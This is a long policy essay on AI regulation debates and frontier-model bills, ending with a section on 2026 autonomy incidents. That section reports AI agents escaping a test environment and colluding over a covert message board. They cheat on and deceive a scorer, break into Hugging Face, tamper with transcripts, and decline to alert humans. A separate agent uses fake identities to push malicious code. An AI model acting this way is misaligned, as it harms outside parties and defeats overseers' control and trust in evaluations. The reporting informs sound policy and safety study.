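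Kahn also doubts that regulation must destroy competition. San Francisco restaurants have to follow food safety and employment rules, and big chains probably find this easier than small cafes do, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. In AI, the cost of computing already keeps most firms out, and a licence could keep out more.

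Some people want more government involvement because they worry about capture. Karpf objects that Amodei would have the state require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He is especially doubtful about Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will end up applying for jobs at the company. He compares the plan to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Banks have embedded supervisors too, but the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. On this view, capture is a reason to strengthen oversight of AI companies and to keep them from designing it.

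### Motors and blenders

The AI researcher Andrew Ng opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because it would have regulated AI technology rather than its applications. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to have safety rules for blenders than for motors, and that no motor manufacturer can guarantee a customer won't build a bomb. If the law made the manufacturer responsible for every later use, the safest choice would be to stop selling motors.

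Part of Ng's argument is that a hospital regulator knows what a diagnostic tool is for and what harm a mistake would do, whereas the developer of a general model does not know all the places people will use it. A Stanford study panel similarly concluded in 2016 that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ so much from one field to another. Issues in Science and Technology endorsed the panel's view but suggested exploring a ban on fully autonomous weapons, so a preference for regulating particular uses can still lead to very strict rules.

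The same essay relied on the assumption that machines "have no goals or motivations of their own", however clever they become, so there was no reason to fear what they might do unprompted. That assumption looks weaker now. Kahn reports that in July 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted research setting and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No customer was using the models at the time, so a rule that covered only applications would not have applied.

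In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) asks where a particular risk arises and whether the proposed rule targets that point. This is a better test than a general preference for regulating uses or regulating models. Biased hiring software causes harm when an employer uses it, so employment law is a natural way to deal with it. A model that escapes during testing causes harm before anyone has put it to use, and only the developer can stop it. Stout sees a strong case against broad rules made in advance, but considers highly capable systems a harder problem.

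### If China does not slow down

While an American company waits for approval, a Chinese competitor can catch up. Sacks expects that China "will not adopt the same constraints", and Thierer told Congress that overregulation would undercut the effort to stay ahead. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) argues that American fear of open models is also ceding ground to China, whose developers have released a series of capable models since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

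Amodei agrees with much of this. He thinks that a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and that autocracies could use powerful AI to make repression permanent. But he attributes much of the American lead to restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. He would tighten them and have democracies share chips and coordinate their safety rules. If the restrictions preserve a large enough lead, the United States can use some of it for testing. Sacks opposes requiring permission for chip exports as well as for models, so he would give up this way of protecting the lead.

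Kahn adds that China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States in some respects, such as the labelling of AI-generated content. He also points out that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating the production and transport of nuclear material. These examples show that regulation and technological leadership can coexist, but not that China would accept limits on its most capable models, which Sacks doubts.

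The argument also works better against some rules than others. A long approval process could cause the United States to lose its lead, but a requirement to protect model files from theft would help keep it, because a Chinese company could use stolen files to catch up. And a lead may not protect against an autonomy failure, since the first country to build a more powerful model could also be the first to have such an accident.

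### AI as normal technology

Most of these objections would apply to any new technology. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one that is specific to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they dispute the idea that AI is on course to become something like a separate species of superintelligent agents. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control.

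Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use. New methods can improve fast while companies take years to turn them into products and longer still to reorganise work around them. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in its maker's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in a hospital evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this slowness to give people time to find and correct many problems.

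Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A highly capable system can do great harm only if it has access to money, machines or networks, and people can withhold these until it has proved reliable. They therefore regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with its makers' intentions, as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but email filters and web browsers can check for other signs of fraud.

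Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They want governments to strengthen cybersecurity, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire more technical experts. These measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few licensed developers, partly because everyone would depend on the same few systems, so a single failure could affect everyone. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make people less safe.

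The Hugging Face attack is hard to reconcile with the more reassuring parts of this view. OpenAI is one of the best-resourced developers in the world, and its models still got out of an environment designed to contain them. But Kahn reports that the company then paused parts of its training for two weeks and introduced closer monitoring and stricter containment, the kind of ordinary engineering response Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. Resilience is also harder to achieve against threats that cause irreversible harm, such as deaths in an engineered pandemic, than against a cyberattack after which a bank can restore its records.

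In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the scope of their view by publishing a list of points on which they agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humans lose control of AI development within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly a system that could match people at almost any task, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that aligning AI with human intentions was an unsolved problem, and both supported transparency and auditing. Their remaining disagreement was largely about how soon such systems would arrive.

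### Which rules the objections reach

Very few of these critics oppose every AI rule. Thierer wanted to pause state rules, but he left room for Congress to legislate and mentioned a bill against non-consensual deepfake images that the House had passed by 409 votes to 2. Sacks wants courts to hold AI companies liable for harm, though people disagree about whether lawsuits can do enough. The critics' objections are strongest against bills like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a federal department to control the technology and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) warns of severe damage to growth, security and free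 speech.

The arguments from the burden of proof and the knowledge problem are mainly reasons to avoid regulating early or in too much detail. They become weaker as evidence accumulates, and they hardly count against a duty to disclose test results. Any rule that slows a useful product sacrifices some of its benefits, so that loss has to be weighed for each rule. The concern about regulatory capture applies mostly to approval regimes and to rules that the largest companies have helped to write.

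Ng's objection is different because better evidence would not remove it. It applies to any rule aimed at models themselves, even a narrow one adopted after years of study. A rule that covered only the most capable models would satisfy many people who fear burdens on start-ups and everyday software, but it would not settle the China argument, because those models matter most in a race with China. A critic worried about both the burdens and China would therefore also need to know how much delay the narrower rule would cause.

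## Binding rules for only the most capable models

Some people would leave ordinary uses of AI to existing law and put binding duties only on the few companies that build frontier models. The duties would grow stricter as evidence of danger accumulated. A bank could change its card-fraud program as freely as it does now, but the developer of a frontier model would have to publish its safety plans. Under the stricter proposals, the developer would also have to let outsiders test the model, and the government could block it.

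Amodei is the best-known supporter of this position, but many legislators and policy researchers hold some version of it. They disagree about how strict the duties should be now.

### Disclosure first

Disclosure usually comes first because it produces the evidence needed to write stricter rules. A developer publishes how it tests for dangerous abilities, what the tests found and what later went wrong. Outside researchers can then compare companies, and legislators can see which risks are real before they write technical requirements. Amodei adds that few policymakers would consider anything stronger while the worst dangers still lay in the future, so Anthropic and other safety advocates backed measures that kept stricter options open.

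California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. (Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need nearly four months to do that many.) Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or similar harm, keep a way to shut them down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

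Anthropic objected to an early draft, partly because it would have let the state penalise a company before any harm occurred. After amendments, Amodei told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. The headline of Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) describes this position fairly.

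Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks.

Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts for advice, and the next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it preferred a federal law to "a patchwork of state regulations" but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington reached agreement.

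### Three state laws

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The company still chooses its own safety standards, but it can be fined up to $1 million for ignoring them or misleading the public about them.

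New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The State Senate's original 2025 bill required developers to have a written safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, and banned deployment if the model would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text much closer to California's. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident once the law takes effect in January 2027.

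Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three laws that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In June, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described it as still awaiting the governor's signature, but by late July a congressional summary listed it among existing state statutes.

Other states are considering similar measures. Virginia has told officials to study independent verification but has not required it. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The proposal has divided Anthropic from Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

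President Trump wants Congress to override state AI rules. In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to do so unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, The American Bazaar, 2026).

### The European Union's duties

The EU AI Act covers more companies, including many whose models are far less capable than the most advanced ones. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for freely available models.

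The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, reduce any systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer does most of this work itself and doesn't need approval before release. But the European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, restrict or recall it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

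Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The EU has since delayed some of the Act's other rules.

### What changed in 2026

Amodei bases his case for moving beyond disclosure mainly on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. He thought its ability to find software flaws made the danger to banks, infrastructure and national security concrete enough to justify mandatory tests. He expected biological risks to follow and thought serious autonomy risks might come soon after.

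*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the announcement also markedly shifted the views of senior Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. In July an AI system broke out of its developer's test environment, and the sponsors of a new federal bill cited the escape as a reason to act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

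These events exposed a gap in the disclosure-first strategy because somebody still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to justify stricter rules. None of the three state laws specifies a finding that would automatically trigger mandatory testing or a power to block a release, so each step needs new legislation. Amodei warns that in the years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses. A legislature could write the triggers into law in advance, but it would have to guess which warning signs will matter, and disclosure was supposed to make that guess unnecessary.

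### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish their safety plans, report accidents and accept audits by licensed private organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It gave the government no veto over releases, as IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out.

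The draft would also have barred states from regulating the development of any AI model for three years. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this ban made it harmful on balance. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called overriding the states a "non-starter". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

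Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It lets the federal government stop a model and bans state laws on fewer topics than before. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties added |
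|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
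| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass, while the licensed verifier judges whether the plan and the way the company carries it out reduce catastrophic risk enough. King favours this arrangement in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards that would soon become obsolete.

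Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model is safe enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is unusual because a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. A private verifier would also have to weigh benefits such as faster cancer research against a small chance of an epidemic, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

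The company hires the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it does not require approval before release. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The power covers development and internal use as well as release, so it could have applied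 to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain harmful acts without human oversight, or evading control. A model that helped a thousand fraudsters steal $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage but might not meet the definition, because no single theft would come close to the $1 billion threshold.

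The word "imminent" could matter a great deal in a misuse case. A developer might release a model that can help make a biological weapon before anyone plans an attack. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the government could argue that the model's ability alone creates a present risk. A company would probably argue for a reading closer to the word's everyday meaning.

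Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the bill's remaining limits on state laws and its lack of a whistleblower channel. States could no longer impose new requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, though they could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill because it gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce but provides for that official's appointment in a line of the definitions.

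The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) recorded no further action by September. That month, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that insiders thought only a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing, had a chance of passing before 2027. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

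Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. Two professors interviewed in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) disagreed about what would follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected Trump to veto any AI regulation that passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the results of doing nothing and might cooperate.

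### What the thresholds miss and whom they might catch

Legislators use compute thresholds because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, whereas a developer has to plan its computing in advance. More computing has also generally produced more capable models. But Newsom's objection still applies, because better methods can give a smaller model the same abilities, and a finished model can often do better by working longer on each question. The FRONTIER Act counts only the computing used in training, not this extra computing.

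The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking better algorithms and cheaper hardware into account, but the Under Secretary may only raise them. This should prevent the expansion that Sacks fears, in which routine projects gradually fall under rules meant for the frontier. However, if developers learned to build a model with dangerous biological skills using less than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law. The European Commission has more freedom, since it can change its threshold and can classify a model below it as a systemic risk.

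The revenue tests leave out some companies too. If a laboratory with no wealthy parent company spent $20 billion on AI but sold nothing, it would stay in the bottom tier. If it used its models only in-house, it would not have to publish a report, since that duty arises when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report critical incidents and obey emergency orders.

A small company might have the opposite problem, because when a developer modifies an existing model, the bill's count includes the computing used to train the original. On one reading, a start-up would become a frontier developer by making modest changes to a very large model that someone else trained. It would face only the bottom tier's duties, but the rulemakers would need to decide whether that reading is correct.

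A compute threshold can still be useful. The largest models usually gain a new ability first, so testing them can give everyone else some warning. If freely available models catch up a year later, the rule will have provided a year to repair software or stock up on vaccines, but it will not have permanently kept the ability from people who would misuse it.

### Anthropic's June proposal and October draft

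Anthropic's June proposal was stricter than the FRONTIER Act in that it would have required outside testing of the models themselves. The government could then have blocked a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of the four areas tested, which include cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those areas and to protect companies from political favouritism. Developers would also have had to meet security standards and regularly let specialists try to break into their systems.

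The bill that Anthropic's staff then showed members of Congress was weaker. Politico obtained a copy and published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay the evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the results.

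*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence, and that the government would have to convince a court before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could act first and defend the order afterwards.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it was already. The government already has some power, which it used in June to make Anthropic cut off allied governments' access to a model. A law that specifies when officials may act can also prevent them from acting in other cases. The FRONTIER Act carries some of the same risk because its emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict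 a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. The advantage is that companies would know the rules and could challenge an arbitrary order.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas in legislative language and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that such a draft need not describe an ideal law, but called it "a very bad sign" that Anthropic had offered these terms as a template. He concluded that the company seemed content with a compromise he found unacceptable. The template matters because opponents in Congress were likely to treat it as the most a safety-minded company could want. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws.

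### Limits on the pace of development

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation that went well beyond the leaked draft. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei also proposed two limits on speed.

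The first is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei has suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

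Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, it could sell the model to hospitals that month if the model passed its tests, but could not use it to help design the next one until the end of April. Its older models could keep doing that work, so progress would slow but not stop. The rule would be hard to enforce. An engineer who asks the new model to repair a data-processing program may be fixing a billing system or preparing the next training run, and an inspector would probably have to be inside the company to tell which. This is one reason the waiting period depends on the embedded evaluators.

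The other limit would moderate how quickly capabilities improve across the industry. Amodei has not explained in detail how a law would do this. A regulator would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate, and would have to decide how much improvement to allow. In October Cimino said that Anthropic was still working out whether ideas like these could be written as legislation.

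Amodei would combine the export controls he already supports with better security and action against copying, to keep China from catching up while American companies slowed down. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and would leave companies open to lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on these points but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

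### Calls for a pause

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, wants developers to pause. Parekh reports that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. However, a short delay at one company may do little if its rivals keep training.

Outside testing can make a company fix the faults testers know how to find. But if nobody can reliably tell whether a highly capable model has harmful goals, a good test result doesn't justify building a more powerful one. People who think testing is this limited want developers to stop until the science improves, and they consider a waiting period of 60 or 90 days far too short. The Sanders-Casar bill would impose a pause.

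A pause would have to cover every country with the means to build frontier models, and governments would need a way to detect cheating. The United States and China have begun to cooperate on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is a much smaller commitment than a pause. If the United States paused alone for long enough, Chinese developers could take the lead.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely if they are careful. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

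## Evidence on autonomy failures

The case for stronger rules depends on the premise that an AI system can fail in ways that ordinary product rules handle poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in what is probably the best-documented autonomy failure so far. Outside investigators have read what the agents wrote during the attack.

### What an ordinary defect looks like

An ordinary defect is repeatable. If a heater overheats because of a loose wire, another heater with the same fault will usually overheat under the same conditions. The defect also stays within the product. A fire may spread to the curtains, but the heater does nothing further to spread it. Nor does the defect adapt when corrected. Once the maker fixes the wire, the heater does not find another way to overheat.

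Product rules depend on three conditions. Faults must be repeatable so that a laboratory can find the cause, the danger must be in the product so that a recall removes it, and nothing can work around a repair, or the repair won't last.

The test is imperfect. Some ordinary faults are intermittent, and a computer worm can spread across the world without any intelligence. A failure can also be very different from an ordinary fault such as a loose wire and still do little harm.

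### What OpenAI asked for and what the agents did

ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tests. Each test gives an AI agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI uses tests like these to find out how dangerous a model could be, so it switches off the filters that normally block hacking. In July it ran tens of thousands of agents on these tests, intending each to work alone and without internet access.

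*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that the instructions were clear that an agent would fail if it did not use the specified weakness.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, although nobody had intended that. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI system. Between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

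Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without doing the task. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, and they spent most of their effort trying to fool that check. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

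OpenAI's technical report describes the attack more simply, as an attempt to find the solutions. Wijk and colleagues used an AI tool to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classed about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' work. If this rough sorting is right, most of these agents were trying to deceive the examiner, which is more worrying than simple copying for anyone who relies on test results.

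Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts. One concluded: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack. A few refused. In another case, an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset but dropped the idea when a second agent objected. In about 1,300 transcripts (records of what each agent wrote and did), the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

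### Two months of warnings

The behaviour had started well before July. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the alarm to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the system they were using for messages. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the crash did not understand the significance of the message board. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several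 warnings and failed to act on others.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. By then, agents had also got deep into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

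The victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so it is hard to believe that this incident was a publicity stunt. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether incidents like this were stunts to show off powerful models.

### The damage

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and access keys, and copied four private collections of source code. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the hacking tests, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

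Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign that the intruder had altered the company's public models. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents also misused an application run by a customer of another company, Modal, and an account at a third company that OpenAI has not named.

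Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the loss was far below the thresholds for catastrophe in the bills before Congress. The incident is evidence of how AI systems can fail, but much weaker evidence of how bad such a failure could get. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that a similar breach at a bank or hospital could have been more serious.

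### Limits of the inquiry

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their investigation. They looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

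The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It accounted for only about 5% of the agents. Its analysis contained errors that took a while to catch, and it once described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

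The agents also tampered with some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of which appeared to be small trials meant to fool the scorer. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records. If they describe the same ones, outside testers will need a way to confirm that the transcripts a company gives them are accurate.

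The basic facts do not depend on the AI tool. Hugging Face separately reconstructed the attack, mainly from recovered agents' logs that it compared with its own records, and OpenAI has admitted the attack. The more detailed claims about motive are much less certain.

### A second case, at a government laboratory

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 harmful actions against real people or organisations without being asked to.

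In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The one-in-five rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a fresh copy of Mythos 5 would take such actions.

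AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent had reason to think there was no legitimate solution. Other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI is unsure whether the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

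AISI caught the problem faster than OpenAI did. A general security alarm went off on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff shut down every run within an hour.

### Reports from other companies

According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that every frontier model AISI tested for cheating did cheat. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger's computers, but the Hugging Face attack began with agents trying to cheat.

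Evidence from everyday use is more limited, and the failures it describes are less severe. In March, Milli Chronicle (2026) described a report in which one AI system deleted and archived large numbers of a user's emails against explicit instructions. Another system in the report was told not to change some code, but set up a second process to change it. If the accounts are accurate, these were autonomy failures, but the harm was closer to what a careless assistant might cause than to a cyberattack.

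### A new kind of failure

On one reading, these incidents are early examples of a failure that will grow as models improve. A weaker model that got stuck would have given up or handed in a wrong answer. These agents kept going, shared what they learned and together did things that a single agent probably could not have done. They attacked Hugging Face because they were persistent and good at hacking, and developers are trying to increase both abilities.

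OpenAI's own data gives this reading some support. The company reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe off-limits systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more common as training went on. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models could already cause a loss of control.

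However, the training data does not show that greater ability alone caused the change. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, so the model was learning to cheat while it became more capable. A developer that stopped rewarding cheating might get the ability without the cheating.

### A failure of security and supervision

The other reading is that OpenAI ran a dangerous experiment carelessly. It gave agents impossible tasks and enormous amounts of time, switched off the safeguards and then overlooked the warnings. Its technical report supports this reading too, since it describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

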